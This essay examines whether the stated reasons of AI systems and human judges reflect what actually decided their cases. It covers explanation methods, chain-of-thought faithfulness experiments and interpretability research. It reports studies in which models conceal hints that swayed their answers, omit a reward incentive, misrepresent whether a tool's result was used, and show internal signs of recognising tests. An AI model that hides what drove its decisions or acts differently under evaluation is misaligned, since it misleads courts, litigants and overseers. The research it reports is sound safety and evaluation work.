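Suppose a scoring model uses only two facts about a tenant, whether she has been in arrears before and whether she missed a hearing. A tenant with neither scores 10. Earlier arrears alone give 30, a missed hearing alone gives 20, and both together give 70. These four scores describe the model's behaviour completely. Real models use too many facts to list a score for every combination, so engineers use methods that reduce the model's behaviour to one number per fact.

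LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, runs the real model on many altered copies of one person's file. It then fits a simple formula, or local surrogate, to the model's scores. The formula is a weighted sum of the facts in the file, and copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit.

Someone has to choose how much more the similar copies count, and that choice can change the explanation. For example, a tenant with both facts against her scores 70. If LIME uses only her own file and the two copies that differ from it by one fact, it gives earlier arrears 50 points and the missed hearing 40. This formula reproduces her score exactly, but it would give a tenant with neither fact a score of minus 20. If all four combinations count equally, the weights become 35 and 25, and the formula gives her 62.5. Both calculations are correct. *Argumentation-Based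 Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes a related method called LORE, which gives a rule instead of weights, along with changes that would have led to a different outcome. Like LIME, LORE works only from the model's inputs and outputs.

Shapley values do away with the setting for similarity. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. For a score, the facts are the team. The method adds them one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how many points each fact contributes when its turn comes. The value for fact *i* is:

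φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of facts, and the sum runs over every set S of facts other than *i*. v(S) is the score when only the facts in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before *i*.

Two facts can come in only two orders. Earlier arrears add 20 points if they come first (from 10 to 30) and 50 if they come after the missed hearing (from 20 to 70), so their Shapley value is the average, 35. The missed hearing adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its value is 25. The two values sum to 60, the full rise from 10 to 70. Shapley values always add up this way, which is much of their appeal.

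They also hide the most important thing about this model. Earlier arrears contribute 20 points by themselves, the missed hearing contributes 10, and the remaining 30 appear only when both are present. The calculation splits those 30 points equally. A model in which the two facts simply add up can therefore have the same Shapley values:

| Facts against the tenant | Interacting model | Additive model |
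|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Earlier arrears only | 30 | 45 |
| Missed hearing only | 20 | 35 |
| Both | 70 | 70 |
| Shapley values (arrears, hearing) | 35, 25 | 35, 25 |

If the court disregarded the missed hearing, the tenant's score would fall to 30 under the interacting model and 45 under the additive one. With a threshold of 40, the hospital letter would change the recommendation only under the interacting model, though her lawyer would see the same explanation from both. In the eviction case, the weight of 33 for the missed hearing did match the drop from 78 to 45, but nobody could have known that from the list of weights.

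A model that uses twenty facts has over a million combinations of them, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Most models also need some entry for attendance, so "leaving it out" means substituting something, perhaps the average tenant's record, and a different substitute can give different values.

Shapley values also cannot show whether a missed hearing may lawfully count against the tenant, because they would be calculated the same way if the factor were her nationality.

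### A score first and an opinion afterwards

A court that finds that weights don't adequately explain a judgment might have a language model turn the score into prose, as in the eviction case. *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* (Pasquale and Malgieri, 2024) examines this design for American disability benefits. More than two million people apply each year, and many wait a long time. Of about a million applicants in one year, 36% were approved at first and 59% eventually, so more than 200,000 people probably had to wait for money they were due.

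Pasquale and Malgieri imagine a system that scores the words in a claimant's medical records. She needs 100 points. The word "ambulates" subtracts 50, because someone who can walk may be able to work, but it subtracts only 25 if the record also shows that she uses a walker and can walk only 300 feet. Machine learning would find exceptions to the exceptions until nobody could explain a particular score in words. A chatbot trained on past decisions could then supply an explanation by looking for precedents and facts that fit the result.

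Reasons produced this way are, by design, written after the decision. Pasquale and Malgieri object partly because they think language models merely predict the next word and cannot apply law to facts, a claim that was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now. But even with a brilliant writer, the design would fail to show what produced the decision. A retired judge given the tenant's file and told to justify eviction would also write about the rent ledger, because she could not know that the missed hearing had pushed the score past 60. Giving the language model the scoring weights would help, but it could still ignore them.

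An easy way to check such a writer is to give it the same file with the opposite result. If it writes an equally convincing opinion for suspending the order, readers can learn nothing about the case from its opinions except which result it received.

Training can introduce the same fault. *JPO (2026)* describes a system that predicts criminal judgments. It learns from sample reasoning written by another model, the "teacher", which sees both the facts and the real judgment. In early experiments the teacher reasoned backwards from the outcome. After the researchers made it reason forwards from the facts, the system predicted sentences better, and its answers responded much more reliably to changes in facts that should decide the case.

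Pasquale and Malgieri would let a scoring system grant benefits without written reasons, as an emergency measure outside the ordinary legal process, but would never let it refuse a claim that is at all plausible. This is a sensible compromise for benefits, since a person who wins has little need for reasons. It does not work in the eviction case, where the landlord has to wait sixteen months for his money if the tenant wins.

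### Planted hints

A language model that reads the whole file and reasons in writing before it answers does not have this fault, because the reasons come first. But the reasons may still leave out something that affected the answer. To test for this, researchers add something to the input that might influence the answer, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the written reasoning mentions what they added.

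In one 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always A. Models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length, using prompts that contained hints. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation should not reassure a judge.

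Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with six kinds of hint favouring a particular wrong answer. For example, one hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another claimed to come from a stolen answer key. A hint counted as an influence only if the model switched to the answer it favoured. The measure is:

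faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

The hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the average faithfulness rate was 69.7%. Rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained almost none of the difference. When a hint had influenced the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 79% of cases for the stolen answer key, 54% for the professor's opinion, and 36% for a false reminder that the model had given the same answer before. The models were therefore less likely to acknowledge the kinds of influence that are more common in court. Case files often contain an eminent expert's opinion or an earlier recommendation by the same system, but seldom a stolen answer key.

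I would not carry these percentages over to a courtroom.

The rates at which models mention hints depend heavily on how researchers word the hints and count the mentions. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75% in Young's test, probably in part because the hints were blunter than Anthropic's. Classifying the same answers differently raises the overall average to 82.6%. Under every method, though, the models left out many influences.

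Where the mention appears matters more for courts. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. One OpenAI model mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its final answers. A judgment is a final answer, so a court that publishes the two pages and deletes the written reasoning may delete the only text that mentions the missed hearing.

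Asking an AI system afterwards why it made a decision may not help much. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So (2026)* describes experiments that insert passages into a model's written reasoning. One passage is an instruction to avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. Such passages affect the models' answers, but the models do not disclose this influence.

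### Paired files

Courts can run a similar test without planting anything, because case files already contain many facts that should not affect the decision. Suppose a court gives a system 200 eviction files twice, changing only the tenant's postcode. The recommendation changes in 30 pairs, so the postcode made a difference in up to 15% of the 200 pairs. The postcode appears in the stated reasons for 3 of those 30 pairs. The other 170 pairs are not evidence that the reasons are faithful, because the postcode had no visible influence there to disclose.

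Some of the 30 flips may be accidents, because a language model can answer the same file differently on different runs. If 15 flips went against the poorer postcode and 15 against the richer one, chance could explain them all. If 24 went against the poorer postcode, chance would be a poor explanation, because 30 coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 700 attempts. The court could then be fairly sure that the postcode mattered, but it could not tell which of those 24 tenants had lost because of it.

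*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that screened job applicants, loan applications and university admissions. Two of the loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the ground that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

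Volokh proposed testing AI judges with paired cases, but testers might never think to test the effect of a hospital stay. Arcuschin and colleagues partly solve this by having a language model read a small sample of files and suggest facts that might matter. A model that read thirty eviction files might well suggest attendance. Their method found effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing that earlier researchers had not looked for. Most of the effects they report are small, and the method does not count an influence as hidden when the model cites it, as the models often did.

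### Citations that do no work

A stated reason can also be unfaithful because it cites something that made no difference to the decision. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested this with legal authorities in *Cited but Not Consulted*. They gave models the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated Article 8, which protects private life. Then they asked whether the same facts violated Article 3, which prohibits torture. The verdict changed in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 14% to 23% when they only reworded the question.

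An unchanged verdict can be correct, because the same treatment can violate both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues also used only 30 cases per comparison, and their models were small by current standards. In another test, they replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and asked the models to choose among five statements of what the court had held. The choice changed in at most 21.7% of cases, which may be reasonable because the surrounding text stayed the same. The experiments are better evidence that a correct citation proves little about what produced a decision than that the models ignored the law.

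*A Positive Case for Faithfulness (2026)* is more encouraging. It finds that, on average, a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict its answers to altered questions. This is close to what the tenant needs, which is to know what change would have saved her home. About 7% of the explanations from the most advanced models misled every predictor, compared with about 15% for small models. If that 7% held for the 30,000 default judgment requests that the Los Angeles court can receive in a year, about 2,100 people would get a misleading explanation.

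### Looking inside the model

All of these tests compare a model's inputs with its outputs. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the total, another worked out that the last digit had to be 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. This description justifies the answer but is false as an account of how the model reached it. The model had probably learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, and had learned to add in some other way.

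*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model receives the activity, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a description of it. Another copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions are poor at first but become more informative as the reconstruction improves.

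In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result, so a reader would have assumed that the answer came from the tool. The descriptions suggested that the model had instead relied on an answer it worked out beforehand, and a separate tracing method supported this. A system could similarly give a court the correct arrears and leave the court believing that the figure came from the ledger.

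Another test gives stronger evidence that the descriptions capture real causes. The user asked for an odd number, but the model was told in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions did. The researchers then edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty. When they converted the edit back into internal activity and added it to the model's own, odd answers became more common.

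The descriptions also contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several points in the text. In the eviction case, repeated references to the tenant's absence would be a good reason to rerun her file with the attendance entry changed, but weak grounds for overturning the order without doing so.

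Courts may need such methods more in future, because models' written reasoning could become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain models completely, which has proved difficult, to working on tools that can improve safety within about 18 months. Turning internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it, but the team does not yet trust them as a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had also given up full reverse-engineering as its main goal a year earlier (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). For now, developers cannot give a court a complete account of how a large model reached its judgment.

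### When the explanation is the procedure

A court could instead use a system that decides by the steps it reports. Cynthia Rudin has long argued for this in high-stakes decisions. She points out that if an after-the-fact explanation matched the original model in every case, nobody would need the original, and if it does not match, it is wrong about some people. In one of her examples, three rules using only age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, the secret tool in the *Loomis* case. One of the rules counts being male against very young defendants. A defendant can read that rule and object to it, which Loomis could not do with the weighting in COMPAS.

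Rudin thinks that simple models often lose little or no accuracy when the data are a table of meaningful facts, as they are in a tenancy score. But these models use only what is in the table, so a three-rule model cannot take account of the hospital letter unless somebody included an entry for excused absences. Without that entry, the model's explanation would describe its procedure accurately, but the procedure would still be bad.

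Argumentation-based systems can represent more of the dispute. In one scheme that Prajescu and Confalonieri describe, a precedent becomes a rule favouring the claimant, a rule favouring the defendant, and a priority rule that settles which prevails. Other schemes record which arguments attack which. In the eviction case, the landlord argues that the tenant missed a hearing and is therefore unlikely to keep to a repayment plan. The hospital letter attacks that inference, and the system rejects the inference if nothing attacks the letter. If the landlord shows that the letter is for the wrong week, the system rejects the letter and accepts the inference again. The system decides by working through these attacks, so a record of them is a faithful explanation, and the tenant can dispute any step.

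Prajescu and Confalonieri consider this the best foundation for explainable legal AI, because legal rules have exceptions and people can contest them. They accept that researchers still need to test it in real courts, and that putting cases into a formal structure is hard, as it was for LexGuard. If a lawyer turns the letter into an argument and decides what it attacks, the system saves her little time. If a language model does it, the same problem arises at an earlier stage, because a model that left out the letter would still produce a flawless record of all the other arguments. The tenant could spot the omission more easily, though, by comparing a short list of arguments with her own file.

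### What a court could demand and test

Lawyers disagree about whether judgments need faithful reasons. A court that wanted faithful reasons from a large model could require less than a full account of the model's workings. The reasons would have to mention every fact that would have changed the outcome if it had been different, and they could not rely on facts that had no influence.

The two pages in the eviction case fail the requirement to mention decisive facts, because they omit the attendance entry, and changing that entry reverses the recommendation. The ban on idle reasons needs more care. If the weights add up, removing the 14 points for irregular payments leaves a score of 64, which is still above the threshold. The payments contributed to the score without being decisive, and it would be odd to forbid the court to mention them. If two reasons are each sufficient, removing either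 one alone also doesn't change the recommendation. Testers would therefore have to remove facts in combination and check the score as well as the recommendation.

Before using a system, the court could test it for omissions with pairs of files that differ in facts suggested by both lawyers and software. To test whether the stated reasons matter, it could borrow a method from *JPO*. Legal experts changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the grade of an injury or the quantity of a drug, and *JPO* measured how often the outcome changed as it should.

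Testing a few hundred files gives useful but limited assurance. If changing the postcode makes no difference in any of 300 pairs, the court can be about 95% confident that it matters in fewer than 1% of similar cases. In a court with 30,000 cases a year, the postcode could still make a difference for almost 300 people.

The test files should also look real. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity that it was treating some exercises as tests, even when its text did not mention this, and more realistic versions reduced those signs. A court could mix altered copies of genuine files into the system's ordinary work, as long as nobody acted on the results. It should repeat the tests after every update. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and that their limits are poorly understood,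 so the court should not treat a pass as permanent.

None of this would show the tenant what happened in her own case. To find out, she would need the court to keep her file, the written reasoning and the exact version of the system, and to let her request another run with one fact changed. A language model might need several runs, because its answers to the same input vary. She might not think to ask about attendance at the hearing, so the court should also test a standard set of changes in every case and attach to the judgment a list of those that reverse the result. If attendance appeared on that list but not in the reasons, the court would have to justify counting it or decide the case again without it.

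## Whether human judges' stated reasons show what produced theirs

No human judge attaches such a list to a judgment, and nobody could easily check one, since a judge asked to decide the case again would remember it. But researchers can give many judges the same case file, randomly assigning them to groups that see different versions of one fact. If the groups decide differently, the fact probably influenced some of the judges, and researchers can read the judges' written reasons to see whether any of them admitted it.

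### A remorseful general and an unrepentant one

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 American federal judges about 50 minutes each to decide an appeal modelled on a real war-crimes case and write a short paragraph of reasons. In the case, a general had supplied an allied army in Bosnia with ammunition, fuel and officers' pay, knowing that it was killing civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The question on appeal was whether that offence requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes. Both sides agreed that his help was not specifically directed at them, so the judges had to acquit him if the offence required this.

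Some judges received the case of Ante Horvat, a Croat who had expressed deep regret and later helped to run a reconciliation commission. The others received Borislav Vuković, a Serb who had mocked the tribunal and said he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Each judge also received one of two earlier decisions by the same appeals chamber. One supported conviction by rejecting the "specific direction" requirement, and the other supported acquittal by stating it. Both precedents were weak enough that a competent lawyer could find a way around them.

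The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but they upheld Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. Three judges seem to have entered "reverse" by mistake, since their reasons argue for upholding the conviction. With those entries corrected, the gap is about 37 points (93% for Vuković and 56% for Horvat).

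No judge gave Horvat's remorse as a reason for acquitting him, according to the written reasons printed in Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix*. Judges who acquitted him despite the precedent for conviction wrote, for instance, that the legal question was still open, or that the law should not criminalise general military support. Several judges who upheld his conviction despite the precedent for acquittal called its key sentence "dicta", a remark the earlier court had not needed to make. The only judge to mention his remorse upheld the conviction and dismissed "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

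Most of these paragraphs would look acceptable in a real judgment. If remorse influenced some of the judges, their reasons were plausible but unfaithful. We cannot tell from the experiment which judges those were, because some would have acquitted either general on the law.

### The same appeal before GPT-4o

In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, each of the four versions of the appeal 25 times. They compared the results with those of the judges and of 91 American law students who had decided the same case in Spamann and Klöhn's *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024).

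| Defendant | Precedent supports | GPT-4o upheld conviction | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (remorseful) | Conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Horvat (remorseful) | Acquittal | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Vuković (unrepentant) | Conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Vuković (unrepentant) | Acquittal | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Like the students' decisions, GPT-4o's clearly depended on the precedent but not on the defendant's character. But GPT-4o was "formalist" only in a relative sense. It still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent supported acquittal, perhaps because it had learned that appeal courts usually uphold convictions.

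GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges and 63% for the students. It never discussed policy, meaning the effect of a ruling on future conduct, whereas the judges did so in 16% of cases and the students in 63%. The students therefore gave rather different reasons from the model, even though they reached similar decisions.

On this evidence, GPT-4o's reasons were more faithful than the judges', since it cited the precedent that affected its decisions and didn't cite the defendant's remorse, which had no effect. But it showed the same fault as the judges when Posner and Saran changed its role in the instructions, asking it to assess the trial judgment as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge. The defendant's character then affected its answers, and its reasons did not mention this. Oddly, it agreed with the conviction more often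 when the general was remorseful.

### Weak points in the experiments

The gap between the generals comes almost entirely from about ten judges, who were given Horvat's case and the precedent for conviction. Only six were given Horvat's case and the precedent for acquittal, so one changed vote would have moved that group's figure by 17 percentage points. A larger study makes chance a less likely explanation. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021) gave a similar appeal to 299 judges in seven countries. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, which the researchers estimated was smaller than that of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant.

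The original materials also contained an error in the prosecution's brief, which said that the precedent for conviction had "required" specific direction when it had in fact rejected that requirement. Spamann and Klöhn say that the judges' written reasons show that none of them was misled, but this evidence is questionable because written reasons in the same study left out what mattered to the decisions. Still, the error cannot easily explain the gap, because every judge who was given Vuković's case and the same faulty brief upheld his conviction.

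Remorse may also be legally relevant. A judge could take it as a sign that the general had lacked a guilty state of mind, although no judge wrote this. The generals differed in nationality and politics as well, so "sympathy" covers several differences.

The comparison with GPT-4o has its own problems. The model worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because it could not process the whole file, in which the judgment alone ran to about 164,000 words. The hundred runs also show only how much one model's answers vary, so they are not equivalent to decisions by a hundred judges.

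Posner and Saran reran the experiment 14 times with other models and randomness settings. In 12 of those runs, the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The defendant's character affected decisions in half of the runs that used the full documents, once in the wrong direction. *Judge AI* suggests that the summaries may have removed the cues for sympathy. That is hard to reconcile with its description of the design, in which the cues appeared only in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

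### A car accident and a cap on damages

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a case more routine for American judges than one about war crimes. A passenger had been badly injured while her friend was driving. Her pain and suffering were worth $750,000, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

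Some of the judges sat in Wyoming, where the law of the place of the accident applies. The others sat in South Dakota, whose looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to mean the state where both friends lived. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, and no evidence that sympathy for either party did. The sympathy effect in the war-crimes case therefore does not carry over to every case.

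In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5, which could read all the materials at once. GPT-5 chose the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges chose it in 52% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Only older models did worse than the judges, and only slightly.

The judges' departures from the law showed some pattern. They applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, when the law required it in 46%. They departed further from the law under South Dakota's standard, which gave them more discretion, than under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges had read a gruesome account of the passenger's injuries and thought it unjust to deny her two-thirds of the money. They also doubt that South Dakota's standard always points to the state where the parties live, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of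 discretion.

### Better at law, or missing something?

A formalist would count these results in the machine's favour, since two generals who gave the same help should not receive different verdicts because one sounds sorry. Coan and Surden (2025) connect the apparent neutrality of AI legal analysis with the formalist hope, dating back at least to Jeremy Bentham, of making law more predictable and judging less subjective.

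Legal realists think that judges also decide by morality, policy and experience, and that this often improves the law. On their view, a judge who avoids the damages cap may have noticed an injustice that a machine applying the rule would miss. Posner and Saran tend toward this view in *Judge AI*, arguing that GPT-4o cannot be the better judge because it decided like the students, and hardly anyone thinks students judge better than professionals.

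That argument is weaker than they suggest. Experienced drivers often keep to the speed limit less strictly than learners do. They can still be better drivers, but speeding is not part of their skill. Experience can also protect judges from bias. *‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?*, an experiment with 253 sitting judges, found that the judges' readings of statutes did not follow their political and cultural values, whereas law students' readings did.

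GPT-4o may also have been able to identify reasons for freeing Horvat that it didn't use in its own rulings. Posner and Saran gave it a classic legal puzzle by Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges with different philosophies decide whether trapped explorers who ate a companion are guilty of murder. They then asked how those judges would rule on Horvat, and it predicted that two would free him, one on moral grounds and one on policy grounds. But when it was told to decide Horvat's appeal as a legal realist, it upheld the conviction every time and used policy to defend the precedent.

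The machine could describe a legal realist's considerations without giving them any weight. Posner and Saran suspect that it had absorbed the "official story" judges tell in their opinions, that they merely apply the law. If so, human judges' incomplete reasons may have helped make the machine's decisions formalist.

On the realist reading, if the judges saw something important in Horvat's remorse, they did not write it down, so the prosecutor had no chance to argue that it was irrelevant. In the eviction case, a judge who liked the tenant might suspend the order and write only about the arrears. The landlord would then have the same complaint about those reasons as the tenant has about the two pages. *Judge AI* says that an AI judge that decided like a realist but wrote like a formalist would be hard to accept in a democracy. It is not obvious why a human judge who did the same should be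 easier to accept.

The judges are easiest to defend where the law gives them discretion, as South Dakota's standard arguably does. Even there, "I think the cap is unjust here" would be a better reason to give the defendant than a technical argument that had little influence on the result.

### What people know about their own reasons

Psychologists have found similar gaps outside the courts. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would. Claude's false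 account of how it added 36 and 59 looks like the same kind of explanation.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. The participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Many explained their choice by citing features of the face they had rejected. The researchers call this choice blindness. In a later experiment they secretly reversed people's answers to a questionnaire about moral issues, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of the reversed answers as their own.

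Judging a case usually takes much longer than choosing stockings, and writing a full judgment can help to produce the decision, because a judge may change her mind when she finds that she cannot defend her first view. Spamann and Klöhn's judges wrote one paragraph under time pressure, and one of them complained that the outcome might have been different with the usual time. Their experiment may therefore make judges' reasons look less faithful than they are in carefully written judgments, though probably not less faithful than they are in a court that handles a case every four minutes. People also report some of their reasoning accurately. A judge who finds two payments missing from the ledger and subtracts them from the amount owed can tell the tenant exactly what she did.

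The best-known evidence against judges is less secure. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues studied 1,112 parole rulings in Israel and found that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero just before the judges' food break, then returned to about 65%. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random, since prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, tended to come last in a session. Danziger's team answered that the pattern remained after they allowed for this. Andreas Glöckner then pointed out that favourable rulings took longer, and showed with simulations that much of the drop could appear if judges avoided starting longer cases just before a break.

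Konstantin Chatziathanasiou has warned against using the "hungry judges" finding to argue for AI in law. Ebrahimi Afrouzi mentions the finding in his own argument but says the argument does not depend on its being true. The finding is poor evidence about stated reasons in any case, because the cause of the pattern in the rulings is disputed. Spamann and Klöhn's study is much smaller but bears more directly on the question, because they assigned the defendants at random and collected the judges' reasons.

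### Is there a double standard?

John Zerilli and three co-authors argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because these critics overestimate how transparent people are. They think explanations of algorithms should be like the ones people give, in terms of beliefs and aims, and that some proposals for explainable AI would require more than anyone needs.

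This is a good reason not to demand an account of a model's internal workings, but it doesn't justify accepting false explanations. The explanation "She is unlikely to keep to a repayment plan" is at exactly the recommended level, yet in the two pages it still hides the missed hearing.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that a double standard is sometimes justified, and that algorithms should then meet the stricter standard. Scale is one reason to agree with them about the courts. A judge's private dislike of people who miss hearings affects only the cases on her list, but the attendance entry affects every tenant the system scores. Another reason is that machines are easier to test and correct. A court can rerun a machine with one fact changed and have its developers repair it, which it cannot do with a judge. People also have a rough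 idea of which prejudices to look for in a judge, whereas few lawyers would suspect a database entry.

Holding AI to a stricter standard than human judges can do harm, however. If a court rejects a system because it discloses only 80% of the influences on its decisions, but keeps judges who disclose a smaller share, the people in court are worse off in that respect. AI systems can be used at scale and are easier to test than judges. These are good reasons to test them more thoroughly, but they don't show that an untested judge's stated reasons are more faithful.

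Ebrahimi Afrouzi says here, as he does about brains, that human failings are "no salvation" for AI judges. He thinks that doubts about judges' reasons call for humility and might support a strong case against the death penalty, but that people can still tell much better outcomes from much worse ones. He adds that critics who want a higher standard for AI than for people should argue for it openly.

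But somebody has to decide the tenant's case. If the stated reasons of human judges and AI both sometimes conceal what produced their decisions, it matters which does so more often, and finding out requires comparing the two directly.

### The same test for judges and machines

Researchers could give several hundred judges an invented appeal and enough time to write a proper judgment, and give the same files to the best current models. *Judges in the Lab* shows that researchers can recruit that many judges. The files should vary several facts at random, including disreputable influences such as nationality and more respectable ones such as an eminent expert's opinion, because the tests with planted hints found that models' explanations disclose some kinds of influence much more often than others. Readers who did not know who had written each judgment would record which influences it disclosed.

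Human judges and AI have to be scored the same way, and researchers can compare judges only in groups. Suppose that 44 of 100 judges acquit the remorseful general and 7 of another 100 acquit the unrepentant one, roughly the rates in the corrected data. If remorse never made anyone more likely to convict, about 37 of the 44 acquittals were due to the difference between the generals. If five of the 44 judgments gave the general's remorse as a reason, then at most 5 of those 37, or about 14%, disclosed what had influenced them. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, none of the judgments acquitting the remorseful general gave his remorse as a reason.

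Researchers should calculate the models' rate in the same way, using the final judgment, since that is what the parties receive. The rates in Young's tests are not comparable, because they count what the models admitted in their written reasoning.

If current models disclosed more of what influenced their decisions than human judges did, critics would find it hard to keep rejecting the models on the ground that human judges give their real reasons. If the models disclosed less, their defenders could no longer say that people are just as bad. The result might also differ by type of influence. Judges might leave out sympathy, for example, while models leave out an earlier recommendation by the same system.

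Judges may be reluctant to take part in such studies. Spamann and Klöhn's invitation promised to destroy any handwritten answers and not to record names. A court could publish the disclosure rate of the particular model it uses, but if judges are tested anonymously, a litigant could learn only judges' average rate, not the rate of the judge in her own case.

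## Whether a human judge who reviews the AI's draft supplies the understanding

Many courts hope that a human judge who reviews and signs an AI's draft will supply whatever understanding the AI lacks. This can work, but it depends on what she does before she signs, and her signature doesn't show whether she worked the case out or only skimmed the draft.

### Three ways to divide the work

The judge may decide first and have the AI write the judgment. Suppose she reads the tenant's file, concludes that the tenant has recovered and can keep up the instalments, and decides to suspend the eviction order. If she gives a language model those reasons and it only improves the prose, the judgment states her reasons. If she gives it only the file and the result, the model has to supply the reasons, and it might rely mainly on the tenant's long record of paying on time before the spring. The parties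 would then receive reasons that the judge did not use, even though she understood the case. She would probably strike out a false statement, but she is less likely to notice a true one that played no part in her decision, given how readily people in the choice-blindness experiments accepted reversed answers as their own.

Alternatively, the AI recommends an outcome and drafts the reasons, and the judge reviews them. They legally become her reasons when she signs, but she may not have based her decision on them. If she reads the two pages and is convinced by the rent ledger and irregular payments, those are the basis of her decision. The two pages then describe her reasoning accurately, although they didn't describe the machine's. This is only a limited improvement. She never weighed the hospital letter, because nothing in the draft directed her to it, and the tenant still doesn't know that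 a missed hearing produced the recommendation. If the judge signs because the system is usually right, she decided on trust, and the two pages describe neither her reasoning nor the machine's.

Finally, the judge can read the file and write down a result and her main reasons before she opens the AI's recommendation. If the recommendation differs from what she wrote, she returns to the file to find out why. In the judgment she gives her own reasons, including any she takes from the AI after checking them. An American judge writing in Judicature describes trying generative AI both to draft factual findings and to review work that the judge's chambers had already done. Reviewing finished work fits this arrangement, but drafting the findings is closer to letting the AI recommend.

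### The review dilemma

As Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects, a judge who decides the whole case afresh makes the AI's decision redundant. If she does anything less, the order still depends partly on a decision that had no proper basis.

He also doubts that judges would keep up a full review. They may defer to an AI more or less than to a colleague, depending on their attitude to technology. Some will be overworked or apathetic, and a ready-made justification makes it tempting to simply approve the AI's draft.

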